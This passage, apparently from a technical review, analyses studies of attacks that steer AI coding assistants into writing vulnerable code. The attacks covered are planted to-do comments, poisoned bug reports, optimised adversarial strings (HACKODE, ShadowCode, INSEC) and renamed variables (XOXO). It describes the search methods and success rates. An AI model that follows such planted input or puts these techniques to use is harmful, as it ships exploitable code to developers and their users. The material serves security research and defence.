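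A developer who writes careless to-do notes would produce exactly the same input, so even a model that obeyed its user perfectly and ignored every stranger would have had no reason to treat the comment as a stranger's. It could have avoided a bad score only by refusing, or by finding a safe way to do what the comment described in unsafe terms. The study therefore measures whether a model complies when its input contains a request for insecure code. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose, as the next step, a test that puts the developer's request and the planted comment in separate places.

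The base models' results fit this interpretation. These models were not trained to follow instructions, yet they produced insecure code about as often as the tuned models. In ordinary source files, a comment describing code usually comes right before that code, so the base models may simply have continued the file in the most likely way.

The comparison group's tasks also differ from the Flask scenarios, so the gap of 74 to 88 points combines the effect of the comment with the effect of the task. Every Flask scenario puts a visitor's input next to a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks in the comparison group offer little opportunity to write a vulnerability.

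The study can't show how much of the insecure code is due to the task itself, but experiments without an attacker suggest that the share could be considerable. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions had weaknesses in such scenarios. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested agents on 186 feature requests from real projects, chosen because human programmers had once written vulnerable code for them. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 57% of the tasks and secure ones for 11.8%, which means that 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure, according to slides by Zhao. Newer models have improved more at making the code work than at making it safe. On the same benchmark, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests in 93.01% of tasks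 and the security tests in 28.49%.

A fairer comparison would give each model the same Flask handler twice, once with a comment containing an insecure instruction and once with a neutral comment. Munir and colleagues say they had no such pairs, and that their detectors might have flagged both versions anyway if the surrounding code already looked dangerous, hiding the comment's effect. A paired test would therefore also need a detector for the specific weakness requested in the comment.

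The team ran one small paired check of whether the comment's position in the file mattered. They placed it at the top, middle or bottom of the file in 30 scenarios and tested two of the tuned models. The rates were between 70.0% and 86.7%, with no significant difference between positions, and neither model ever refused.

The paper opens with an example from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the ten in the study. In July 2026, the model refused a direct request to let a visitor's input set administrative attributes, but it wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a to-do comment in a completion task. This was a single pair of requests outside the measured set, so it illustrates that the form of a request can matter, but not how often. It also isn't evidence about instructions planted by strangers, since the developer could have written either version.

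### The same weaknesses with a neutral prompt

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, come closer to isolating the effect of the instruction. They tested five types of weakness under several versions of the prompt. The neutral version gave no guidance on security. A second added a comment with an explicit instruction to use an insecure method, such as building SQL queries by joining strings. A third gave only a hint, for example by describing the code as a quick prototype that could skip validation.

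| Model | Neutral prompt | Insecure directive | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 80% | 10% |

The directive accounted for almost all the difference between safe and vulnerable code from the two OpenAI models. This supports the claim that an instruction in a comment can cause the weakness, which the Oxford comparison could not establish. However, the models are old and the figures are rough. The paper's tables do not always agree. For GPT-4, the three attack conditions average 33%, but the summary gives 40%.

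CodeLlama complied far less in this study than a larger CodeLlama model did in the Oxford study, where the larger model wrote vulnerable code 77.6% of the time. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Del Orbe and colleagues' automatic analysis counted a weakness only when a majority of three scanners agreed, while the Oxford team accepted a finding from any of five detectors. The comments also had different roles, since the Oxford comment defined the task, whereas a directive to join strings only tells the model how to do a task it already has.

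The success rate also varied with phrasing: comments with words such as "must use" or "required" succeeded 58.3% of the time, appeals to backward compatibility 51.7% and claims about speed 36.8%. The AIShellJack tests had also found that an instruction's success depended more on its claim to authority than on the justification it gave.

Unlike the Oxford team, Del Orbe and colleagues found a strong effect of position. Attacks succeeded in 62.1% of cases when the planted text came 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written, and in 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens away. The two results are compatible because the Oxford handlers were short, so a comment at the top of the file was still close to the missing code, and the prompt told the model to look for it. In a real project, a planted comment in a distant file would probably have less influence than it did in the Oxford tests.

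### Patches that pass their tests and are still vulnerable

Coding agents are usually given larger jobs than completing one function, such as fixing a reported bug in a real project. If the project's tests then pass, the developer has some reason to accept the patch. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) studied patches that fix the bug and pass every test but contain a security weakness. They call these functionally correct yet vulnerable (FCV) patches.

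Some weaknesses arise without an attack. The team examined the correct patches that four models had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and found a weakness in 4.3% to 6.0% of them, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, yet 79.3% of its working solutions to the feature requests in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* were insecure. The two studies used different methods to find weaknesses, but the gap shows how much a baseline depends on the choice of tasks.

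Peng and colleagues attacked the agents by appending a few suggestions to the bug report. The suggestions read like advice from a helpful developer and tie the weakness to a plausible purpose, such as easier debugging. One version proposes writing the values of variables to the program's log, which can expose passwords or personal data to anyone who can read it. The attacker needs one attempt and no knowledge of the model. According to the project page for *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, an honest developer could also trigger the attack by copying contaminated advice from a website into a report.

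In this experiment, the agent has a real task, and the planted suggestion is added to it. The team counted an attack as successful only if the patch fixed the bug, passing all the tests, and also contained the specific weakness they had targeted. Both conditions are stricter than the Oxford study's rule. The agent gets the same bugs to fix with and without the attack.

The attack worked to some degree on all twelve combinations of three agents and four models. The logging suggestion was by far the most effective, succeeding in 40.7% of cases for GPT-5 mini in the OpenHands agent. The rate of this weakness rose from 0.8% with the clean report to 54.2% with the altered one for Kimi-K2, and it rose from 9.5% to 19.0% for Qwen3-Coder. Suggestions that led to SQL injection, cross-site scripting or the execution of arbitrary code succeeded much less often, so the average success rate over all four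 weaknesses was only 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.7% for GPT-5 mini.

Peng and colleagues suggest that agents add logging readily because it is a normal part of debugging, whereas training has made them less likely to use functions that execute arbitrary text. A general reminder to write secure code helped only a little, lowering Kimi-K2's rate for the logging weakness from 54.2% to 43.3%.

They also replaced everything the agent did before writing the patch with a recording of a clean run. The logging attack still succeeded in 47.5% of cases for Kimi-K2. The team attributes this to contamination of the model's key-value cache, which stores the results of its earlier calculations. More simply, the planted suggestion was still in the context when the model wrote the patch. Someone monitoring only the files the agent opened and the commands it ran would have seen nothing wrong.

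### Whether the vulnerable code can be reached

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) object to the FCV attack because a weakness in a patch is harmless if the program never runs the code that contains it. When they adapted the attack to their own tests, which asked for a weakness that lets an attacker run operating-system commands, the agents tended to write the vulnerable function without ever calling it. The attack compromised between 0% and 20% of correct patches when they counted only functions that other code called.

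The objection does not apply to the logging weakness, because Chen and colleagues tested a different weakness. A line that logs a password exposes it whenever the surrounding function runs.

The SWExploit attack rewrites a genuine bug report, adding false technical details that lead the agent to connect the harmful code to the rest of the program. Across twelve combinations of agents with Claude and Gemini models, 71% to 91% of the correct patches contained vulnerable code that the program could reach. The project's tests missed the vulnerability because the harmful code runs only on an input chosen by the attacker. Attempts to exploit the correct patches with a limited set of inputs succeeded on 10% to 73% of them, depending on the agent and model.

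The 91% is the share of correct patches that were vulnerable, not of all attempts. It comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simple agent that fixed only 11% of the bugs, so roughly one task in ten ended with a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent fixed 48% of the bugs and 78% of the correct patches were vulnerable, so about 37% of all tasks ended with such a patch. The Claude Sonnet 4 result is therefore more dangerous for a project that merges whatever passes its tests.

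Chen and colleagues call the output vulnerable, but code that waits for a secret input and then runs the attacker's command is more like a backdoor, such as the one Unit 42's assistant wrote, than a careless database query. Unlike that assistant, the repair agents received no explicit instruction to deceive anyone. The attacker presented the harmful behaviour as part of the bug.

In both of these studies, the attacker planted the instructions in a bug report, not in the source code. The maintainer has asked the agent to resolve that report, so the agent has to take some of the requests in it seriously. A stranger who reports a bug may legitimately ask for more logging. Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text would not determine whether the agent should grant that request.

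### More recent tests

The models in these insecure-code experiments are all at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026, and tests of newer models mostly measure other harms. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), planted instructions to take harmful actions succeeded in 23.3% of 30 cases with Codex running GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so it may have followed fewer planted instructions partly because it did less overall.

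Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the website hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attempted attacks on other people's agents. More than half targeted agents that projects used to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. One bug report contained hidden instructions for such an agent to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak. The researchers then replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models playing the targeted agents. The attacks succeeded against one of the models, a small, fast one, in 19% of cases.

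That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about innocent-looking planted requests for insecure code. A model can learn to recognise a hidden order to copy out an access token as an attack because it has no innocent explanation, but advice to log a few more variables looks like something a colleague might write. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini followed such advice most often, and the team considered them the most capable of the four models tested.

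## Meaningless strings that steer the model towards vulnerable code

An attacker who plants an instruction in a file risks discovery, because anyone who reads the file can understand the instruction. Some attackers avoid this by planting a meaningless string instead, which they find by automated search. The surrounding code can be entirely correct, so a developer who checks it for bugs will find none.

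### HACKODE

One such attack, HACKODE, published in April 2025, targets assistants that look up solutions online before answering programming questions. The attacker adds a string to a page that contains a correct code example. When the assistant fetches the page, both enter the model's context, and the model writes a vulnerable version of the code.

The attacker can't know how a developer will phrase the question, what instructions the assistant will add, or what template it will use to arrange everything into one prompt. A string that works for a single prompt is therefore of little use. The attacker needs one that works for most of the prompts in which the page might appear. The usual way to write such an aim is to look for the string s that makes this sum as small as possible:

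Σ −log P(y | t(i, q, r + s))

Here r is the correct example, q the developer's question, i the assistant's instructions and t the template. P is the probability that the model answers the resulting prompt with the vulnerable code y. The sum runs over many combinations of q, i and t.

The logarithm heavily penalises a string that fails on any question. Suppose one string gives the vulnerable code a probability of 0.9 for one question and 0.01 for another. Its total is about 0.1 + 4.6 = 4.7. A second string that gives 0.5 for both questions has a total of about 1.4, so the search selects it over the first.

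To prepare, the attacker picks an example that assistants are likely to consult, decides what the vulnerable version should look like and assembles a varied set of likely prompts. The attacker then searches for an effective string by repeatedly altering it and keeping the changes that make the vulnerable version more probable across the whole set of prompts.

### A limit that is one too high

One of HACKODE's examples is an off-by-one error in a buffer, a fixed block of memory that a program fills with data. The following C lines illustrate the error.

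```c
char name[16];                  // positions 0 to 15

if (i < 16)  name[i] = c;       // correct
if (i <= 16) name[i] = c;       // off by one: can write to position 16
```

The buffer has sixteen positions, and because C counts from zero, the last is number 15. The faulty line also allows position 16, which is just past the end and may belong to another variable. Writing there can corrupt the program's data or crash it, and in some programs an attacker can exploit the overflow to do more damage. Both lines behave the same on shorter input, so ordinary tests are likely to pass.

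The page shows the correct limit, and the model has to depart from it for the attack to work. The correct and vulnerable versions differ by a single character, so the string only has to change one small choice, and the model can write everything else as it normally would.

Research on readable injections suggests that such small departures are easier to obtain. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared instructions to abandon the user's task with instructions to complete it but introduce an error. They tested seven models and gave the attacker three attempts per task. On language tasks, asking for the error raised the success rate by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. The rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained against prompt injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The experiment did not involve meaningless strings, but it suggests that HACKODE succeeds partly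 because of its choice of target.

### HACKODE's results and its main assumption

The researchers tested HACKODE on 35 Stack Overflow questions and four open models, two general-purpose and two specialised in code. The average success rate was 84.29%, which matches 118 successes in 140 pairings of a question with a model. With 35 questions, one more success raises a model's rate by almost three points, so the second decimal place is not meaningful. On a real application, the rate was 75.92%.

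These rates apply once the assistant has fetched the altered page. They don't account for the chance that it picks that page over others, or that the developer accepts the code.

HACKODE also assumes that the victim's model derives from an open model that the attacker can study. The search has to compare the probabilities that a model gives to safe and vulnerable code, and a company that keeps its model private doesn't normally reveal enough for that. The assumption is reasonable for a product built on a published model, perhaps with some extra training, but much less so for a product whose model isn't related to any published one. Two other attacks, ShadowCode and INSEC, offer some evidence on how well an attack can work without this assumption.

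### ShadowCode

ShadowCode, first posted in 2024, is older than HACKODE and closer to the case of a poisoned project. Its attacker places a 12-token string in a software library or in a store from which an assistant retrieves code.

The attacker begins by writing a mock source file. It contains the imports that the vulnerable code would need, some unrelated code as noise, and a last line that stops where the vulnerability should begin. In one case, that line sets up encryption but stops before naming the mode. The attacker wants the model to fill in ECB, a weak mode that reveals patterns in the data because it encrypts identical blocks identically.

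The search then uses the model's gradients, which estimate how replacing each token of the string would change the probability of the target code. Computing them requires a copy of the model. ShadowCode gives extra weight to the first tokens of the target code, because a model writes one token at a time and high probabilities for later tokens don't help if the first one fails to appear. It also reserves two of the string's 12 positions for keywords taken from the target code or from the line before it. For one target, a command that deletes all files, the search had a success rate of 0% with neither refinement.

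The team tested 13 targets in up to three programming languages and counted a success only if the model wrote code equivalent to the target in the right place. As alternatives, they also tried an adapted version of an existing gradient search and a hand-written instruction of under 30 tokens.

| Model | No attack | Hand-written instruction | Existing gradient search | ShadowCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
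| CodeGemma-2b | 12.2% | 18.3% | 44.6% | 82.0% |
| CodeGemma-7b | 8.4% | 26.2% | 43.4% | 86.6% |
| CodeGeeX2-6b | 15.0% | 11.2% | 41.9% | 84.9% |

Readable instructions did poorly in the ShadowCode test, whereas plain comments usually led to vulnerable code in the Oxford experiment. Munir and colleagues contrast their Oxford attack with specially crafted strings and conclude that a plain insecure instruction is enough. The two tests differed in where the instruction appeared and what counted as success. In the Oxford experiment, the comment was itself the task, and any medium-severity weakness counted. ShadowCode's hand-written instruction was an extra remark in code about something else, and the model had to produce one exact target. An attacker who can write the to-do comment for the missing code has little need to optimise a string. Optimisation is more useful when the attacker controls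 only some other part of the context.

The strings, which the team optimised on CodeGeeX2-6b, also worked on products whose exact models the team didn't know. In the CodeGeeX application, which runs some version of that model, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of Python cases, 80.4% of C and C++ cases and 71.7% of Java cases. In GitHub Copilot, which then used an unrelated OpenAI model, the rates were 90.4%, 67.7% and 74.4%. ShadowCode's headline figure of more than 90% for the two products therefore holds only for Python. Even so, the Copilot result shows that HACKODE's assumption is not always necessary, because a string can work on a model with no known connection to the one the attacker studied.

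In one of the Copilot tests, the string was in a comment inside a helper function in a different file. When the developer called that function, Copilot suggested the command that deletes all files. On open models, the string also worked outside comments, as the value of a variable or as text for the program to print, although success rates fell by 5.6 to 14.6 points.

### INSEC

An attacker using INSEC needs no copy of any model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Jenko, Mündler and colleagues found their strings solely by sending requests to a model and examining the code it returned.

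The search keeps a pool of 20 candidate strings. In each round, it replaces random tokens in them, asks the model to complete a few security-sensitive pieces of code with each candidate inserted, and keeps the 20 strings that most often lead to vulnerable completions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, the search cost at most $5.80 per type of weakness.

The finished string is five to ten tokens long. The attack places it in a comment directly above the line the model is to complete, and uses the same string in every request, whether or not the code is security-sensitive. In one example, which resembles the database search function, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct normally wrote a parameterised query, but with the comment present it inserted the value directly into the SQL text.

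Jenko and colleagues tested 16 types of weakness in five programming languages. They used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws, with a separate query for each weakness. CodeQL was 98% accurate in a manual check. The share of vulnerable completions rose by about 50 percentage points across the models, and from 22% to 73% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The final results come from only four new tasks per weakness, though with 100 completions of each.

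The attack did little harm to the rest of the models' work, which matters because a developer would soon stop using an assistant whose ordinary suggestions had become unreliable. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot passed nearly as many functional tests as before, and the worst-affected model lost less than 22% of its passes. Jenko and colleagues point out that ShadowCode's tests didn't cover this.

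INSEC's weak point is how the string gets into the request. Jenko and colleagues built an editor plug-in that secretly alters the Copilot extension, so the developer never sees the comment. But a malicious plug-in can already run any command with the developer's permissions. An attacker with that access could steal passwords or edit the code directly, and would choose INSEC mainly to stay unnoticed. The researchers name other routes, such as intercepting requests or offering a doctored version of a model's interface, but all require control over the traffic between the developer and the model.

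INSEC's success rates are weak evidence about poisoned source code, because its string never has to appear in a project file. The attack puts the string in a comment directly above the line the developer is writing, which an attacker who can alter only a library can't do. Jenko and colleagues tried other positions, but none gave as good a balance between making the code vulnerable and keeping it working.

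| | HACKODE | ShadowCode | INSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An open model related to the victim's | A copy of some open model | The ability to send requests to a model |
| Where the string goes | A web page with a correct code example | A library or a store of code examples | Every request, directly above the line to complete |
| Result on open models | 84.29% success on average | 82.0% to 86.6% success | About 50 points more vulnerable code |
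| Result on products or commercial models | 75.92% success on one application | 67.7% to 93.3% success on two products | From 22% to 73% vulnerable code on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct |

INSEC's strings also transferred between models, though less effectively. Strings optimised for StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised the share of vulnerable code from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to 55% and 59%, compared with 73% for strings optimised for that model. Together with ShadowCode's result on Copilot, this suggests that keeping a model private reduces the danger but does not remove it.

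### Whether a meaningless string is prompt injection

*ShadowCode* calls its attack external prompt injection. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that looks for statistically odd text among other signs, also classes ShadowCode and INSEC as prompt injection, of the indirect kind. Yet a person reading one of these strings would find no request in it.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the broadest definition. It defines a prompt injection as an input that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, and says the input does "not need to be human-visible/readable". All three attacks meet this definition, but it is too broad because it would also cover a misleading variable name or a flawed example that changed the model's output.

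*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to accomplish an injected task "instead of the target task". On a strict reading, this excludes all three attacks, because the model still does what the developer asked, but insecurely. A looser reading could include them, since the definition allows the attacker to choose any injected task, and "write this buffer code with the wrong limit" might count as one.

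Gong and colleagues drop the requirement that the model abandon its task. They count an answer that is correct except for one planted error as a successful injection, provided the model made the error by following an instruction written by the attacker. Under this definition, a meaningless string that steers the model towards vulnerable code is a prompt injection only if the string counts as an instruction.

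Jenko and colleagues write that their string "acts as an instruction", and attribute the attack's success partly to models' ability to follow instructions. Their search method lends this some support. Most of their searches start from something readable, such as a note to use certain insecure functions or a false claim that the program has already made the input safe. These starting notes alone brought the share of vulnerable code to 50% in one test. Later mutations replace some of the words with symbols, emojis and letters from other scripts, until most strings make no sense to a reader, though they may still be garbled instructions. ShadowCode's keywords are also consistent with this view. The string for the file-deletion target includes the name of the deletion command, which an alert programmer might recognise.

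There are also reasons to doubt that the string works as an instruction. The attack worked on StarCoder-3B, a model built to complete code, which may just have continued the file, as the base models did in the Oxford experiment. A prompt can also make generated code less secure without containing a hidden message. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny changes to prompts for three models in five programming languages, and found that changing a single character sometimes turned secure output into vulnerable output. A change that small is a typing error rather than an instruction. An optimised string could exploit the same fragility, except that the attacker has searched for a change that reliably pushes the model towards vulnerable code.

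Researchers could test whether a model processes the string as an instruction by asking it to explain or paraphrase the string, or by comparing the string's effect on the model's internal state with that of a readable instruction. Until someone does, it is safest to say that these attacks have the same source and result as prompt injection, though how the string produces that result is unknown. A filter that looks for commands in comments will probably miss the string. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text will help only if the model processes the string as an instruction.

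### No known replication on newer models

There appears to be no published replication of HACKODE on a model released in 2026, and no replication of ShadowCode or INSEC that reports separate results for models from 2025 or 2026. The original experiments used models that are small or old by current standards. Jenko and colleagues warned that more capable models might be more vulnerable, because the stronger models they tested kept writing working code under attack. This makes the attack harder to notice on a strong model, but does not show that it succeeds more often.

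*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites earlier work for the opposite view, that the best models have become resilient to adversarial comments in code. However, the remark comes from a study of models that search code for vulnerabilities, and a model that does this well may still write insecure code.

*CodeSentinel* has the closest thing to a newer test. Before applying their defence, Cheng and colleagues measured attack success rates of 18.32% for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and 24.14% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-lite, both small models in their families. The rates pool six types of attack, including ShadowCode and INSEC but not HACKODE. Of the other four, two rewrite code without changing what it does, and two try to deceive models that audit code. If all six had equal weight, the average rate for ShadowCode and INSEC on the GPT model could be anything from 0% to about 55%.

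## A renamed variable that leads to a missing security check

In Cross-Origin Context Poisoning (XOXO), the attacker only renames identifiers in working code. The program runs exactly as before, and the file contains no command and no flaw. Unlike an optimised string, the new names don't look strange to someone reading the file. Štorek and colleagues, of Columbia and Stanford universities, presented the attack at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

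### The attack on GitHub Copilot

The demonstration used a small polling website written in Django, a Python framework. One of its files had a global setting named `USE_RAW_QUERIES`, with the value True. A developer asked Copilot to complete the code for a new page that searches the poll questions by their text.

When the file used the setting's original name, Copilot suggested a parameterised query. After the attacker renamed the setting to `RAW_QUERIES`, Copilot put the visitor's search term straight into the SQL text, which made the page vulnerable to SQL injection.

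Copilot made the vulnerable suggestion repeatedly across sessions, but only when the setting had its new name. The attack still worked when the researchers moved the setting to another file and imported it from there. Copilot's filter, introduced in February 2023 to stop vulnerable suggestions, did not stop this one.

The tests covered Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub before publishing, and their later experiments suggest that GitHub has fixed this case. Because the case involves one rename in one project, other renames may still cause the same problem.

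### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in this scenario is a malicious contributor with commit rights (permission to change the project's shared code). They work out which function a colleague is about to write, perhaps from a feature request, and which assistant the colleague uses. The assistant is often easy to identify because many companies license only a few. The attacker then recreates the colleague's setup, tests renames in private and commits one that works. The colleague receives it with the next routine update.

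To recreate the setup, the attacker needs to know what the assistant adds to the context. They could find out by intercepting its network traffic, as Štorek and colleagues did for Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. All seven automatically included code from the file the developer was editing. All except Continue also used other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody could use code from other projects. The extra material came mainly from files open at the same time, the chat history and import statements. Developers could add files to the context but could not exclude any, and none of the assistants let them view or log the context.

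The intercepted traffic also showed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, for three of the products. Copilot, Cody and Continue all set it between 0 and 0.2. At these settings a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a rename that works on the attacker's machine will probably work on the colleague's too if the context is the same.

That condition is hard to meet, because the colleague may have different files open or describe the function differently. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a rename found in one context may fail in another. The Copilot attack still worked after one change of context, when the setting moved to another file. In their larger experiments, Štorek and colleagues searched for a new rename for every prompt and scored it on that same prompt, so the results can't add much on this point. HACKODE instead searched for a single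 string that worked on many prompts.

Someone with commit rights could write vulnerable code directly, but XOXO offers deniability. The flaw first appears in code under the colleague's name, while the attacker's own commit looks like minor cleanup. The attacker has less control, however, because the colleague has to request the expected function and then accept the suggestion.

### How the search finds a rename

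The researchers wrote a program, Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), to find renames automatically. The Cayley graph maps every possible sequence of renames, where each step makes or undoes one rename. The graph is far too large to explore completely, so the program uses the model's confidence to decide where to look.

For a prompt c and the model's answer y, the confidence is the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

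α(c) = (1/|y|) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₍<t₎)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model assigned to token t given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their logarithms add up to about −1.02, and dividing by three gives an α of about −0.34. If the probabilities after a rename are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, α falls to about −0.71. Dividing by the length prevents a long answer from seeming less certain just because it has more tokens.

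Earlier research had found that models tend to be more confident when they are right. A rename that lowers confidence may therefore bring a wrong answer closer, even if the present answer is still correct. Štorek and colleagues then examined what happens when an attacker combines two renames, gᵢ and gⱼ, that each lower confidence. They expected this relation:

α(gᵢ · gⱼ(c)) ≤ min(α(gᵢ(c)), α(gⱼ(c)))

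Applying both renames should leave the model no more confident than applying only the more damaging one. Measurements on open models and two sets of programming tasks strongly supported this, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The test compared averages, so it shows a general tendency, and individual pairs can be exceptions.

The program first tries a random sample of single renames and records the model's confidence after each one. If any rename makes the model fail, the search ends. Otherwise, the program combines the renames, starting with those that lowered confidence most, and checks the model's answer after each addition. It repeats both stages with new samples until the model fails or the program runs out of queries.

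Confidence guides the search, but the formula doesn't account for security, so separate tests have to establish whether the new answer is vulnerable. Unlike users of HACKODE and ShadowCode, the attacker therefore can't choose a particular weakness. In a real project, the attacker would also have to write the tests for a function that doesn't exist yet.

### Results on eight models

For the main experiments, the researchers imitated an assistant's prompt. Each prompt contained the task and three solved tasks, chosen at random from the same benchmark, which stood in for the rest of the project. It also included instructions to follow the style and naming of the supplied code and to reuse its functions where possible. The researchers set the temperature to 0, and the attack changed only names.

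HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378 problems) are benchmarks of short, general programming tasks. On these benchmarks, the attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into one that failed at least one test. To test for vulnerabilities, the researchers used the Python part of *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. On CWEval, the attack succeeded if an answer that had passed both kinds of test still passed the functional tests but now failed a security test.

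| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval | Average queries per CWEval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 2,927 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% | 3,239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3,719 |
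| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% | 5,839 |

The Claude figures come from an unguided search of single renames, because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide token probabilities. The other figures come from the guided search.

Štorek and colleagues report average success rates of 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities across 17 types of weakness. Those averages count each of the six open models twice, once for the guided search and once for an unguided one. Counting every model once, as in the table, gives 84.2% and 52.5%.

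The bug rates are higher partly because any failed test counts as a bug. In one example, Claude's function for differentiating polynomials failed only on constants, where it returned a list containing zero instead of the empty list the benchmark expects. Zero is the correct derivative, so the function only broke a convention that the task never stated. Other failures were probably more serious, but the bug rates measure how easily a rename changes an answer, and most of those changes need not help an attacker.

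### What the success rates mean

The vulnerability rates are based on very few tasks. Before the attack, the models solved between 36% and 52% of the CWEval tasks both correctly and securely. All the known baselines are multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of about 25 tasks. The attack could then succeed on only 9 to 13 tasks per model. Claude's 40% vulnerability rate would be four tasks out of ten, and GPT 4.1's 50% would be five or six tasks. One more successful attack would raise a model's rate by 8 to 11 points. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, although Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B resisted noticeably better than the rest.

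A success also means something different here from what it meant in the Oxford experiment. Munir and colleagues tried one comment per task and counted how often the model wrote vulnerable code. In XOXO, the program could try thousands of edits on a task, and a single vulnerable answer was enough. Even an edit that almost never works can produce a high rate on those terms. If each rename had only a one in a thousand chance of removing a security check, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 4,000 attempts would be

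1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

XOXO's 52% is therefore not comparable to the Oxford rates of 77% to 92%. It means that the search could find a harmful rename for about half the tasks. It doesn't measure how likely an ordinary rename is to cause harm, which maintainers worried about accidents would want to know.

The difference matters less to an attacker, who can make all the failed attempts in private and commit only the rename that works. A low temperature makes the result fairly repeatable. Against GPT 4.1, each successful attack on CWEval changed a single name, which appeared in slightly more than one place on average.

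The guided search also added little on the security tasks. It raised the success rate by 2 to 7 points for five of the six open models and lowered it for the sixth, but none of these differences was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Trying enough random renames worked nearly as well. The confidence formula helped more with bugs, raising the success rate by up to 8.79 points, but the models are vulnerable mainly because their answers are unstable.

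### Vulnerability by omission

Štorek and colleagues describe three of the vulnerabilities in detail. In the first, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects a visitor to a web address only if the address belongs to a given domain. The attacker renamed a parameter from `results` to `adapter_mode` in an unrelated function, one that saves text to a temporary file. Simplified, the model's check changed as follows:

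```python
# Safe: the domain itself, or a name that ends in a dot plus the domain
host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)

# Vulnerable: any name that ends in the same letters
host.endswith(domain)
```

If the domain is example.com, the second version also accepts attackerswebsiteexample.com, because it doesn't require the dot.

In the second case, GPT 4.1 had to store a visitor's text in an HTTP header, one of the lines a server sends before a web page. The original answer rejected text containing line breaks, because line breaks would let an attacker add their own headers or content. After the attacker renamed a function that produces a welcome message, the model left out that check. In the third case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original answer made a username safe to display on a web page and included a comment explaining that this prevents cross-site scripting. After a rename elsewhere,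 Claude inserted the username unchanged.

The vulnerable answers work and contain nothing that looks wrong, so a reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than spotting a suspicious line. The Copilot search function fits this pattern less well because the model assembled the query in an unsafe way that a trained reader would recognise.

Models also leave out such checks when nobody is attacking them. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on all 119 CWEval tasks, in five programming languages, with no planted content. On the header task, nearly all the working answers from almost every model were vulnerable. The main exception was GPT-5, which wrote a safe version more than half the time. They didn't test GPT 4.1, but their results suggest that its safe answer before the rename was unusual. The rename may have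 only led GPT 4.1 to leave out a check that most other models already omit.

A model can omit a security check only where the check is optional. In one CWEval task, the model writes code to verify a signed token, and the code should accept only the expected signing algorithm. In Go, 73% of the working answers were vulnerable, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library can't read a token unless the code names an algorithm, so the model can hardly leave that step out. A renamed variable should rarely lead to a missing check when the library requires one, though nobody has tested this.

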